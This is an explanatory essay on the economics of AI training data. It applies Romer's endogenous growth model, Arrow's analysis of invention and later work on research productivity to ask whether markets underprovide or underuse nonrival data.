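# AI Training Data as a Nonrival Input: What Romer's Growth Model Predicts About Its Value and Underprovision

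## Nonrival goods, excludable goods and AI training data

Training data is the material developers use to set an AI model's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. It includes text, images, labels, demonstrations, tasks and records of how people use a product. Any number of firms can train on the same dataset at the same time, which is not true of most inputs to production. In 1990 the economist Paul Romer built a theory of long-run growth on ideas, which also have this property, and concluded that markets pay for too few of them. It is less clear whether his conclusion applies to training data, because data goes out of date and each additional batch tends to help less than the one before.

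The archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit, is an example of such joint use, because one laboratory's download leaves the same data available to the next. About once a month, Common Crawl publishes a new crawl of more than two billion web pages, which anyone can download free. It cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which found that developers had trained at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 on filtered versions of the archive. OpenAI lists Common Crawl in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure that European Union law requires. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group that graded 38 such disclosures, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most providers name Common Crawl.

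The archive's funding is small. Using tax filings, Card found in *Financing Common Crawl* that Elbaz's foundation gave around $4 million from 2007 through 2022 and that the only other contribution was $155,000 from Microsoft, for a total of roughly $260,000 a year. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic donated $250,000 each, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. By then running costs had reached "millions of dollars", and Skrenta (2025), the nonprofit's director, described the gifts from AI companies as a small fraction of its needs in *Setting the Record Straight*. This money pays for copying the web, not for writing it, which leaves open who pays for training data, how much they pay, and whether the world produces enough of it.

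### Rivalry and excludability

Economists answer questions of this sort with two properties of goods, which Romer took over from a textbook on public finance. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and nonrival if any number of people can use it at once without leaving less for the others. It is excludable if the owner can stop others from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treats rivalry as a purely technological matter, and excludability as a product of technology and law together. A software company, for instance, can rely on copyright or on encryption to keep people from copying its code. The two properties give four kinds of good:

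| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A loaf of bread | A parking space at a shopping centre |
| **Nonrival** | Encrypted software | Basic scientific research |

Only one car fits in a parking space, and the shopping centre could in principle post a guard, but the guard would cost more than the space is worth. Excludability depends on the cost of enforcement as well as on whether enforcement is possible. Basic research is a public good, meaning it is both nonrival and nonexcludable, and governments commonly fund it. Romer was interested in the lower left cell. A firm that invents something cannot earn back what the invention cost unless it keeps at least some people from using it free.

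Training data is nonrival, and how excludable it is depends on its owner and the law. Common Crawl's archive is open to anyone, while a self-driving car company's driving records are almost fully excludable. Jones and Tonetti (2019) point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that the method of machine learning is public, while each firm keeps its own driving data private. Few datasets remain fully excludable, because they are easy to copy. In *Nonrival Goods After 25 Years*, Romer looked back on his 1990 paper and described excludability more starkly, as depending on a policy choice about rules. His 1990 wording fits data better, since a login page or an encrypted server keeps people out whatever the law provides.

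A person's skills are rival. Romer's example is the ability to add, which is rival because whoever has it can be in only one place at a time, and because training a second person costs as much as training the first. The same is true of a dermatologist's ability to recognise a tumour. But the labels the dermatologist attaches to skin images are nonrival, because once they exist, every hospital and software firm can train on them. Much of the paid production of training data converts rival skills into nonrival records in this way.

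One objection to calling data nonrival is that it loses value as more firms get it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, note that buyers pay a premium for exclusive access. But the dataset still trains as good a model for the second buyer as for the first. The first buyer loses a competitive advantage, which affects its profits but not what the data can do. A stronger objection is that use can destroy data's usefulness. If the questions and answers of a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) spread across the web and developers train on them, the benchmark no longer measures anything for anyone. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas accordingly call data nonrival only "in principle", and Stern (2024), a legal scholar, likewise treats rivalry as contingent rather than strictly either-or. Romer himself called nonrivalry an idealisation. It holds well for training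 data but badly for data that developers use to test models.

### What nonrivalry does to production

A production function gives the output that a firm or a country gets from each combination of inputs. Romer writes it as F(A, X), where X stands for the rival inputs, such as factories and workers, and A for the nonrival ones. He imagines a maker of disk drives. Engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, after which one factory with 100 workers produces 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (The paper has "2 trillion megabytes", evidently a slip for bytes.) If the firm builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, it gets 4 million megabytes, and nobody has to design the drive again. Production thus has constant returns to scale in the rival inputs:

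F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X)

If the firm also puts 20,000 hours into the design, and this yields a 30-megabyte drive, two factories make 200,000 drives with a total capacity of 6 million megabytes. The firm has doubled every input and tripled its output. Economists call it increasing returns when doubling every input more than doubles output. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, shows that nonrivalry produces increasing returns whenever additional knowledge is at all useful.

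For data, Jones and Tonetti use the function

Y = D^η × L

where Y is output, D the amount of data, L the number of workers, and η (eta) the data elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises when data rises by one percent. Let η be one half, a value that makes the arithmetic easy and is no estimate of the real one. Ten workers with 100 units of data produce 10 × √100 = 100. Twenty workers with the same data produce 200, and twenty workers with 200 units produce about 283.

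The marginal product of an input is the output that one more unit of it adds. In this example, an eleventh worker adds 10, and a 101st unit of data adds about 0.5. Suppose the firm pays every input its marginal product, as in the textbook case of perfect competition. Paying ten workers 10 each uses up the entire output of 100, leaving nothing to cover the additional 50 needed to pay 0.5 for each of the 100 units of data. Jones explains that someone can earn money from a nonrival input only if some other input is paid less than its marginal product. In practice, that requires some power to charge more than production costs.

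The same function has diminishing returns to data alone. With ten workers, going from 100 to 200 units of data adds 41 to output, and the next 100 units add only 32. This is consistent with increasing returns when a firm adds workers and data together. Evidence that each extra dataset helps less than the last therefore does not show that nonrivalry is unimportant, but diminishing returns do lower the price a sensible buyer would pay for another dataset.

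How much wider use of data improves living standards depends on whether it has a level effect or a growth effect. Take an economy with an income of 100 that grows by 2% a year. A level effect might raise income to 110 once, after which growth continues at 2% and people stay 10% richer than they would have been. A growth effect might instead raise the growth rate to 3% permanently. After ten years, income would be almost the same in both cases, at 134.1 with the level effect and 134.4 with the growth effect, so a decade of statistics would barely distinguish them. After 35 years, income would be 220 with the level effect and 281 with the growth effect.

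Jones gives the simplest model with a growth effect, in which every unit of capital (or of knowledge, in another reading) yields the same output however much the economy already has. If a unit yields 0.25 a year and 3% of the stock wears out each year, an economy that invests 20% of its income grows by 0.25 × 20% − 3% = 2% a year indefinitely, and one that invests 24% grows by 3%. This result depends on the absence of diminishing returns. Jones and Tonetti describe the productivity gains from sharing data as "level effects", and do not claim that data lacks diminishing returns.

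### By-products and deliberate production

Growth theories also differ on why nonrival inputs are produced. In Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, knowledge is a side effect of investment in machinery, because firms learn by doing. Romer objected that this leaves out companies that fund research because they expect to profit from it. Training data is produced in both ways. The amount produced as a by-product depends on how much people write, drive or chat, so a low price for data may hardly reduce it, while the amount produced deliberately depends on what the producer expects to earn. The disclosure categories in the European Commission's *General FAQ* (public datasets, private datasets, scraped data, user data and synthetic data) are of limited help in separating the two, because they classify data by how the developer obtained it rather than why it was produced.

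Web text is a by-product as training data. People wrote it for readers, customers or colleagues, and developers later collected and filtered it to train models. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for GPT-6 Astra, and says it collected crawled material from roughly March 2013 to May 2026.

Licensed archives have the same origin, although AI companies pay for them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list OpenAI's deal to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years and Google's payment of about $60 million a year to Reddit. A payment for articles from 2015 buys access to them, but it cannot have caused anyone to write them. It can affect production only if the publisher commissions new articles because it expects to license them too.

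Commissioned expert work is the clearest case of data made on purpose. OpenAI and its suppliers had experienced professionals produce examples of real office work for GPT-6 Astra. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* lists custom datasets "developed for AI-training purposes". Mercor, a company that finds experts for AI laboratories, had annualized revenue of about $450 million in 2025, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. That is well over a thousand times what Common Crawl used to receive in a year.

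Tasks with automatic checks are a newer product. Typical examples are a programming problem with a set of tests and a mathematical question with a known answer. The model makes many attempts, a program marks each one, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists reinforcement learning data among the training material for Gemini 3 Pro. Somebody has to write the task and the checking program, so these tasks are also produced deliberately, even when they are based on an old exam paper or a public code library.

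Usage records are the by-product that economists have studied most. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every unit of consumption produces one unit of data, as each mile driven adds a mile of driving records. Google trains on people's chats with its Gemini apps, and OpenAI on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to the user's settings. Companies collect most of this data without an invoice. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe this as an implicit exchange, in which a company offers a free or cheap service and takes rights over the data in return. A firm with many users gets far more of this data than a new firm, which gets almost none.

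Finally, synthetic data is text or other material that a model or program generates for training. Developers produce it deliberately, mainly using computing time rather than human effort. OpenAI generated some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra with its own general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also uses specialised models, both its own and third-party ones, for purposes such as adding data in languages, subjects and tasks where suitable material is scarce.

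### Underprovision and underuse

"Too little data" can mean underprovision, where people produce less of a good than would be best for society, or underuse, where the good exists but fewer people or firms use it than would be best. Suppose a dataset costs $10 million to make and is worth $4 million to each of five laboratories. Its total value of $20 million exceeds its cost, but no laboratory will make it alone, so it is underprovided. Suppose instead that the dataset is worth $12 million to one laboratory and $2 million to each of the other four. The first laboratory will make it, but if it keeps the data to itself, the data is underused, and the other four miss out on $8 million of value even though copying would cost almost nothing.

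Weak property rights lead to underprovision, but strong ones let the owner charge prices that shut users out. Romer credits this trade-off to William Nordhaus in *When Should We Use Intellectual Property Rights?*, where his example is the sharing of music files around 2001. If sharing cut the industry's revenue, he expected record companies to keep producing boy bands but drop marginal projects, such as a decade of work on unreleased recordings by Buffalo Springfield. He weighed this loss against a gain to listeners of $36 billion a year, assuming 1.5 billion downloads a month with an average value of $2. That was nearly as much as the industry's worldwide revenue of $37 billion. The $2 is a guess, halfway between zero and the $4 price of a single, so the estimate shows only that losses from underuse can be as large as the whole market.

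The trade-off for data depends on how the data came about. A rule that forced car makers to share their driving records would do little to stop people from driving, though it might lead some firms to record less. A rule that forced firms to share the expert answers they commission would remove much of their reason to commission them.

Most of the theory of data markets concerns underuse. An early abstract by Jones and Tonetti (2018) asked, "Do markets produce the right amount of data?" The published abstract omits this question, and Jones and Tonetti (2020) concentrate on firms that hoard data for fear of creative destruction, the replacement of an established firm by a rival with a better product. In their example, hospitals each train diagnostic software on their own patients' skin images, although software trained on everyone's images would save more lives. Those images already exist.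 A model in which data accompanies consumption is a poor guide to provision, such as whether anyone would pay specialists to photograph and label rare tumours that no hospital has on file.

### Two meanings of distilling

A hospital that refuses to share its images can still sell the software it trained on them. In training, sometimes called distilling data into a model, the developer adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions closely match the data. The trained model is, in Jones and Tonetti's terms, an idea, meaning a set of instructions that any number of computers can follow at once. Distilling makes data easier to profit from because customers can benefit from the images without seeing them.

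In model distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, without needing access to the data used to train the other model. OpenAI's use of its older models to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra is close to this, but it takes place within one company. A competitor that collects enough of the hospital software's diagnoses can train its own program on them, and so obtain part of the value of the hospital's images even if the hospital shares none of them.

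## Romer's model and why markets make too few ideas, 1962–1990

A competitor that learns from the hospital's software without paying for it poses an old problem in the economics of invention. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information. He expected competitive markets to devote too few resources to it because invention is risky, because it is hard to charge for information, and because an invention costs the same however widely people use it. Romer's 1990 model built a theory of growth around such a good.

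### Arrow on the market for information

Research often fails, and few people can afford to lose the money they put into it. Insurance would spread the risk, but an inventor who is paid for failing has less reason to succeed, just as an owner whose building is insured for more than it is worth has a reason to burn it down. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects at once. Arrow considered this an imperfect solution and expected private investors to still avoid some risky projects that were worth their cost.

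A successful inventor may still struggle to get paid, because anyone who buys the information can reproduce it at little or no cost and become a competitor. The inventor could keep the information secret and use it alone, but other firms may be able to make better use of it. Patents help only partly, because using the information in production reveals some of it and employees take what they know to their next job. Arrow gives the example of discovering, after elaborate tests, that a metal resists high heat. To reward the discoverer in full, the law would have to require payment from every manufacturer that uses the metal for this reason, every inventor who tests related metals because of the result, and everyone who benefits from what those inventors find. Arrow concludes that patent laws would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to do this on a large scale.

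Buyers also face a paradox, because they do not know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it free. Secure property rights would solve this by letting the seller reveal the information first and charge for its use afterwards. Without them, buyers may base their offers on the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose half of all test reports are worth $100,000 to a manufacturer and half are worth nothing. A manufacturer that cannot tell them apart will pay at most $50,000, so a laboratory that needs $70,000 to write a good report will not write it. Sellers of training data face a version of this paradox.

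Arrow also described the trade-off between underprovision and underuse that Romer later credited to Nordhaus. Once information exists, the best price for it is zero, or whatever it costs to transmit. But inventors in a market economy earn money through property rights over their inventions, and people underuse the information "precisely to the extent" that those rights succeed. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful only in further research. The value of such a result is harder to predict than that of a production method, and the result is harder to charge for.

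He also compared the reward for an invention in a competitive industry with the reward in a monopoly. Suppose buyers want 100 units of a product minus one for every dollar of its price, and an invention cuts the unit cost from $60 to $50. Competing firms sell 40 units at $60, and an outside inventor can charge them a royalty of $10 per unit, or $400 in total. A monopolist that makes the invention itself raises its profit from $400 to $625, a gain of only $225, because it was already earning a good profit with the old method. If firms sold the product at its new cost, customers would gain $450. Even in the competitive industry, the inventor's reward is less than the possible benefit to society, and this generously assumes that royalties are easy to collect.

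Arrow noted that some information arises "as a by-product of other economic activities", as when a business owner learns about demand by trading. The usage records of AI companies are another example. His argument about incentives has little force for such information, because no one has to set out to invent it. His argument about use still applies. Arrow regarded the difficulty of keeping information private as an advantage in this respect, because it spreads existing information more widely.

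He concluded that government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, would have to fund part of deliberate research, as it already did in agriculture, medicine and aeronautics. He was less sure how such a body should decide how much to spend or how it could keep researchers efficient. A comment by C. J. Hitch, printed with the paper, illustrates the difficulty with military aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the winner of a flying competition received a production contract. By the time Hitch wrote, the US Air Force was choosing between drawings and usually paying for them. Companies promised too much, and the winner faced no competition after it was chosen.

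### Knowledge in growth models before 1990

In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, each additional machine per worker raises output by less than the one before, so investment alone cannot keep incomes rising. Lasting growth requires improving technology, which Solow treated as coming from outside the economy. All firms use it without paying anyone. In Karl Shell's models of the 1960s, the government provides the technology instead. Romer objected that both approaches leave out research done for profit. Academic scientists had worked out electromagnetism, but private firms developed magnetic tape and the home video recorder because they expected to sell them.

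Arrow published a second paper in 1962, on learning by doing. One of its examples is the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which made no new investment for 15 years while output per hour rose by almost 2% a year. In Arrow's model, knowledge increases with the total investment an industry has made, and it immediately becomes public. A single firm is too small to affect the total, so it takes knowledge as given and has constant returns to its own machines and workers, while the industry as a whole has increasing returns. Because no single firm has increasing returns, Arrow could still assume perfect competition. But returns to capital still diminish when the number of workers is fixed, so income per person stops growing if the population stops growing.

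Romer's *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986) removed that limit. He treated knowledge as a capital good whose marginal product rises as the economy accumulates more of it. Firms produce knowledge deliberately, and part of what each firm learns spills over to the others. Doubling research effort yields less than double the new knowledge, which keeps growth from becoming infinitely fast, but the growth rate can still rise over time. Because firms ignore the benefit to others, they invest too little in knowledge.

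Romer cited as evidence the productivity growth of whichever country had the most productive economy at the time. Output per hour fell by 0.07% a year in the Netherlands from 1700 to 1785. It then rose by 0.5% a year in the United Kingdom from 1785 to 1820 and by 1.4% a year from 1820 to 1890, and by 2.3% a year in the United States from 1890 to 1979. These figures are hard to reconcile with a theory in which growth slows as countries become richer. They are weaker evidence for Romer's own explanation, because the effect of returns to knowledge cannot be separated from that of other changes using four long-run averages.

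By 1990 Romer had concluded that his 1986 model was flawed in its account of who pays for research. He had assumed constant returns to a firm's machines, workers and private knowledge taken together, so a firm had to double all three to double its output. A competitive firm could then pay for all of them out of its revenue. But private knowledge that comes from research is nonrival, so a firm that opens a second factory can reuse the design it already has. The money that the 1986 model set aside for research would actually have to go to land, managers and other rival inputs, which the firm would otherwise lose to other users.

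Romer objected that models of learning by doing work only if the knowledge is completely public. He cited Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed in 1988 that competition among many firms breaks down if firms can keep even part of what they learn to themselves. Their result is relevant to usage records, which companies keep private. Another group of models in the late 1980s avoided the problem by treating all knowledge as skill. Skills are rival, so competitive firms can pay for them, but unlike a design, a skill is lost when its owner dies.

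### Why competition cannot pay for a design

In the disk-drive example, a second factory doubles output without requiring a second design. Suppose interest on the $10 million factory is $1 million a year, the 100 workers earn $3 million in total, and materials are free. Each of the 100,000 drives then costs $40 to make. If competition pushes the price down to $40, the firm takes in $4 million, all of which goes to the lenders and the workers. If engineers earn $50 an hour, the 10,000 hours of engineering cost another $500,000, which the firm never recovers. A second factory would add $4 million in revenue and $4 million in costs, so expanding would not help the firm recover the cost of the design. At $45 a drive, the firm could recover that cost in a year, but only if it could stop other firms from copying the drive and selling it for less.

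The general argument uses the production function F(A, X), with A for the nonrival inputs and X for the rival ones. Write MP for the marginal product of an input. Because doubling X alone doubles output, paying the rival inputs their marginal product uses up exactly what the firm produces:

X × MP_X = F(A, X)

If A is useful at all, its marginal product is above zero, and the full bill exceeds the firm's output:

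X × MP_X + A × MP_A > F(A, X)

The loss is therefore A × MP_A, whatever the size of the firm. Jones finds much of this reasoning in a 1973 paper by Shell. Shell used replication to show that payments to capital and labour would leave nothing for invention, but did not arrive at a model of steady growth.

Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, answered economists who doubted that the problem was serious. A nonconvexity here is the kind of increasing returns that a one-time design cost creates. One objection was that nobody can double all of an economy's inputs, because land and managerial talent are in limited supply. Romer called this "a red herring". The relevant test is whether one firm could double its output by drawing inputs away from others, because that determines what it can afford to pay for those inputs.

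Another objection was that increasing returns disappear in a large market. They do for a factory that has to be a certain size to run well. Its costs per unit rise again beyond that size, so a large market has room for many such factories, each producing at its lowest cost. The cost of a design, however, is spread over every unit made, so the design cost per unit keeps falling as output grows. With the invented costs above, a drive costs $45 if the firm makes 100,000 of them, $40.50 if it makes a million and $40.05 if it makes ten million. Arrow had used "indivisibility" for both cases, which Romer thought imprecise.

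Better property rights also don't restore ordinary competition. Dividing common land into private fields can stop farmers from overgrazing it. A stronger patent on an Intel chip may be good policy too, but Intel will still charge more than the chip costs to make, because the patent is meant to allow this. A fully enforceable legal right to a dataset would have the same effect.

### The three sectors of the 1990 model

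If firms cannot recover design costs under perfect competition, some must have the power to set prices. Romer therefore modelled an economy in which many firms each hold a monopoly on one product and anyone can enter by paying for a new design. The economy has two kinds of labour, both in fixed supply. Human capital (H) reflects education and experience, and basic labour (L) is work that any healthy person can provide.

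The research sector employs an amount H_A of human capital to produce designs for new kinds of machine. A is the number of designs that exist. In the intermediate sector, each firm buys one design, receives a patent that never expires, and rents out the machines it builds. Firms in the final-goods sector combine these machines with L and with the remaining human capital, H_Y, to produce the economy's output:

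Y = H_Y^α × L^β × (x₁^(1−α−β) + x₂^(1−α−β) + … + x_A^(1−α−β))

Here x₁ is the number of machines of the first design in use, x₂ the number of the second, and so on. The exponents α and β are the shares of output that go to human capital and to basic labour. Each design has its own term in the sum, so a new design never makes an old one obsolete. Romer admitted that this was unrealistic but adopted it to keep the mathematics manageable.

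New designs arrive according to

Ȧ = δ × H_A × A

where Ȧ is the number of new designs a year and δ measures how productive research is. A itself appears on the right because researchers learn from existing designs. In Romer's example, the inventor of a widget can stop others from making widgets but cannot stop the inventor of a "wodget" from studying the widget's patent. A design is therefore completely excludable when firms use it for production and completely nonexcludable when they use it for research.

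This equation allows growth to continue indefinitely. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × H_A, which stays constant if the number of researchers does. This result depends on research output being proportional to A. Suppose there are 100 designs and researchers add two a year, a growth rate of 2%. With 10,000 designs, the same researchers add 200 a year, which is still 2%. If their output rose only with the square root of A, they would add 20 a year, and growth would fall to 0.2%. It would fall further as people left research, because wages in the final-goods sector rise in proportion to A and research wages could no longer keep up.

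Romer therefore described unbounded growth as "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the proportional form because it was convenient and because he saw no recent evidence that research opportunities were running out, a judgement that later economists disputed. For training data to play the same part as A, a larger stock of data would have to make producing more data proportionally easier, which is a demanding condition.

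### Prices, wages and the growth rate

Let one machine take one unit of output to build, so that supplying it costs the interest rate, r, each year. (Romer's growth rate is the same for any other building cost.) To rent out one more machine, its maker has to lower the rent on all the others of that design, so the additional revenue is only 1−α−β times the rent. The maker does best where this equals r, which gives a rent of

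p = r / (1−α−β)

If α and β are both one third, the rent is three times the cost. The maker keeps a fraction α+β of its rental income as profit, which is two thirds in this case. Firms bid for the patent until its price equals the present value of all future profits, which is the annual profit divided by r.

Researchers earn what their designs sell for, and people with human capital move between research and final production until both pay the same. This condition links the economy's growth rate, g, to the interest rate:

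g = δH − Λr, where Λ = α / [(1−α−β)(α+β)]

A higher interest rate reduces growth because the cost of research comes now and the profits come later. Savers supply the other half of the answer. They ask for an interest rate of r = ρ + σg, where ρ is the rate at which they discount the future and σ, the curvature of utility, measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value to them. Putting the two together gives the market's growth rate:

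g = (δH − Λρ) / (σΛ + 1)

If α and β are each one third, the discount rate is 0.02, the curvature is 2 and δH is 0.11, then Λ is 1.5 and g is (0.11 − 0.03) / 4, or 2% a year. Since g equals δ × H_A, about 18% of human capital (0.02 / 0.11) is in research. The interest rate is 6%. The inputs to this example don't come from any actual economy.

Basic labour does not appear in the formula because, with Romer's production function, its two effects on research cancel. More workers make machines more profitable, which raises the reward for research, but they also raise the pay of human capital in final production. Romer warned that these effects would not cancel exactly with slightly different functions. Human capital does matter, because if δH were below 0.03, the reward for research would be too low for anyone to do it and growth would be zero.

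If two identical economies of this kind merged, δH would double to 0.22, and growth would rise to 4.75% because ideas are nonrival. As Romer pointed out in the companion paper, engineers in two isolated countries solve the same problems twice, and one country's engineers could stop work without reducing world output. After a merger, the engineers can work on different problems.

Romer cited Kenneth Sokoloff's study of patents in the early nineteenth-century United States as evidence that larger markets encourage invention. Patenting rose sharply in counties that gained a canal or a newly dredged river. Sokoloff and Zorina Khan also found that people with general knowledge moved in and out of inventing with the business cycle. These findings support Romer's premise that inventors respond to profit, but they don't test whether inventors invent too little.

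### What the market leaves unpaid

To find out whether growth is too slow, Romer compared the market with an imaginary planner who knows everything about the economy and allocates its resources to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner's growth rate is

g* = (δH − Θρ) / (σΘ + 1 − Θ), where Θ = α / (α+β)

In the example, Θ is one half and g* is 0.10 / 1.5, about 6.7% a year. The planner puts 61% of human capital into research, compared with the market's 18%.

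Part of the gap arises because every new design makes all future research more productive, but its inventor is paid nothing for this spillover. In the example, a design that earns $6 a year sells for $100 at an interest rate of 6%. Paying inventors for what each design adds to later research would have the same effect as subtracting the growth rate from the interest rate. With 2% growth, the rate would fall to 4%, and the same $6 a year would be worth $150.

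The rest comes from how machine makers charge. Suppose a new design raises final output by 9 units a year. If α and β are each one third, 3 units go to human capital in higher pay, 3 to basic labour, and 3 to the machine maker in rent. The maker pays 1 in interest and keeps 2 as profit. The capital in the new machines would have produced 3 units elsewhere, so the economy's net gain is 6, and the maker's profit is a third of that. In general the fraction is 1−α−β, and the price of a design reflects only that fraction of its worth.

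This second loss depends on Romer's assumption that the maker cannot observe how customers use its machines and so has to charge everyone the same rent. A seller who could charge each customer a different amount would earn more. An owner of training data who negotiates separately with a handful of laboratories may be better able to do this than a maker of disk drives.

The formulas make it possible to correct one loss at a time and compare them:

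| What inventors receive | Growth rate | Human capital in research |
|---|---|---|
| Market profits only | 2.0% | 18% |
| Market profits and the value to later research | 3.2% | 29% |
| The full net gain in output | 5.0% | 45% |
| Both (the planner's choice) | 6.7% | 61% |

With these numbers, the gain that machine makers fail to capture matters more than the spillover. Romer's December 1989 draft based the case for a subsidy on the spillover alone. In the published version, he added the monopoly price as "an equally important reason".

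The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed shares. If human capital received one sixth of output and basic labour one half, with δH lowered to 0.065 to keep market growth at 2%, the planner would choose 4.8% growth. But the planner's growth rate is higher than the market's for any values that Romer's model allows, because Θ is always smaller than Λ and each of the two corrections raises growth.

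### The case for a research subsidy

Romer concluded that the government should subsidise research, funded by a tax that does not change people's behaviour. In the example, the subsidy would have to cover about 81% of researchers' pay to raise growth to 6.7%. He wrote that subsidising the accumulation of designs could achieve the social optimum, but this is true only of the growth rate. Machine makers would still charge three times their cost, so designs would be underused. The model's equations imply that final-goods firms would rent only about 19% as many machines of each design as the planner would provide, and that output would be some 42% lower with the same designs and workers.

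The government could instead pay two thirds of every rent. Firms would then pay the true cost of a machine and rent the right number, while makers would collect the full net gain from their designs. This subsidy alone would raise growth to 5%. A smaller research subsidy, of about 43% of researchers' pay, would make up for the spillover. When a nonrival good is both too scarce and too expensive, subsidizing its use can therefore reduce both problems, while subsidizing its production reduces only the scarcity.

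A subsidy for building machines, such as an investment tax credit, would not change long-run growth in this model. It raises the return to human capital equally in research and in final production, so nobody changes jobs. In Arrow's learning-by-doing model and Romer's own 1986 model, the same subsidy speeds up growth, because in both, knowledge increases along with capital. If the government could not steer people into research, Romer's second choice was to subsidise education and training, since a larger stock of human capital would lead more people into research.

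The model could not show how large the underinvestment is in practice. In the companion paper, Romer cited work that found high private and social returns to research compared with other investments, and he presumed from this that too few resources went into research. He also acknowledged that in models Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman were then developing, an economy could do too much research even when knowledge spilled over to others.

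## How far the underinvestment result holds, 1992–2020

In Romer's model, doubling the number of researchers doubles an economy's growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that industrial economies have not grown this way. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development (R&D) rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in the late 1980s. In Romer's model, a fivefold increase should have raised 2% growth to 10%. But *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) reports that income per person grew by 2.20% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and by 1.74% after 1970. Growth averaged 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994, only slightly above the 1.75% average from 1870 to 1929.

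### Growth when ideas get harder to find

Jones kept most of Romer's model but changed the equation for new ideas to

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here Ȧ is the number of new ideas a year, L the number of researchers, A the stock of existing ideas, and δ a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and allows for duplicated effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, and if it is lower, they find less than twice as many. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if past discoveries make research easier, and negative if researchers have already solved the easy problems. Romer's equation is the special case in which both exponents are 1.

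Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g:

g = δ × L^λ / A^(1−φ)

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. When the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g. For any φ below 1, the long-run growth rate is therefore

g = λn / (1−φ)

With λ at 0.8, φ at 0.2 and 2% more researchers each year, g is 0.8 × 2% / 0.8, or 2%. Economists call this growth semi-endogenous because people still produce ideas for profit, but the long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can grow, and ultimately on population growth. If the number of researchers stopped growing, income would eventually stop growing too.

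The change greatly alters the predicted effect of research policy. Suppose a subsidy permanently doubles the number of researchers relative to its original path. In Romer's model, growth rises from 2% to 4% and stays there. In the example above, growth jumps to about 3.5%, is still near 2.5% after 50 years, and eventually returns to 2%. The stock of ideas is 53% larger after 50 years than it would have been without the subsidy, and eventually twice as large. The subsidy has only a level effect, but it takes so long to play out that several decades of data could make it look like a growth effect.

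Nonrivalry still matters after the correction, and Jones argued in his 2019 review that it becomes more important. If a fixed number of researchers can make knowledge grow exponentially, as Romer assumed, then incomes would keep rising even if knowledge were rival. Without that assumption, growth depends on everyone being able to use the whole stock of ideas. Adding 1% more people and 1% more computers to an economy leaves computers per worker unchanged, whereas adding 1% more people and 1% more ideas gives every worker more ideas to use. Production still has increasing returns, so a larger population with more researchers is richer per person. Because ideas cross borders, the relevant population is that of all countries doing research, so Germany need not be richer than Luxembourg.

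In this framework, population growth accounts for only about 20% of American economic growth since 1950. Rising education, better use of people's talents and a growing share of workers in research account for most of the rest. None of these three trends can continue forever, so Jones sees reasons for growth to slow, though automation and AI might offset the slowdown.

The sign of φ also affects whether the market does too little research. In Romer's model φ is positive, so each discovery makes later research easier, and the inventor is not paid for that benefit. When φ is negative, discoveries make later research harder, and inventors do not pay for the harm.

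### Evidence on research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested Romer's assumption that research productivity is constant, both for the whole economy and for individual products, firms and industries. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of progress, such as crop yields or the density of computer chips, divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

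Research productivity fell in almost every area studied. Chip density has doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. A typical decline was about 5% a year, so research effort has to double roughly every 14 years to keep growth steady.

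Jones's review converts these results into values of φ, assuming no duplication (λ = 1):

| Evidence | φ | Long-run growth if researchers increase by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | about 0.75 | 4% |
| Individual firms | about 0 | 1% |
| Whole economy | about −2 | 0.33% |

The rows measure different things, and doubling chip density is a much smaller gain for the economy than doubling overall productivity. An estimate of φ therefore means little without its unit of progress. The formula also assumes that φ is constant, but Jones sees no obvious reason why it must be. Discoveries could become easier to find after a period when they were harder to find.

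Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on an earlier version of the study, questioned using a constant percentage gain per researcher as the benchmark. By that measure, going from one million transistors to two million is the same progress as going from one thousand to two thousand, although it adds a thousand times as many transistors. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but it does not solve the problem for Romer's equation, which requires constant percentage gains from a constant number of researchers.

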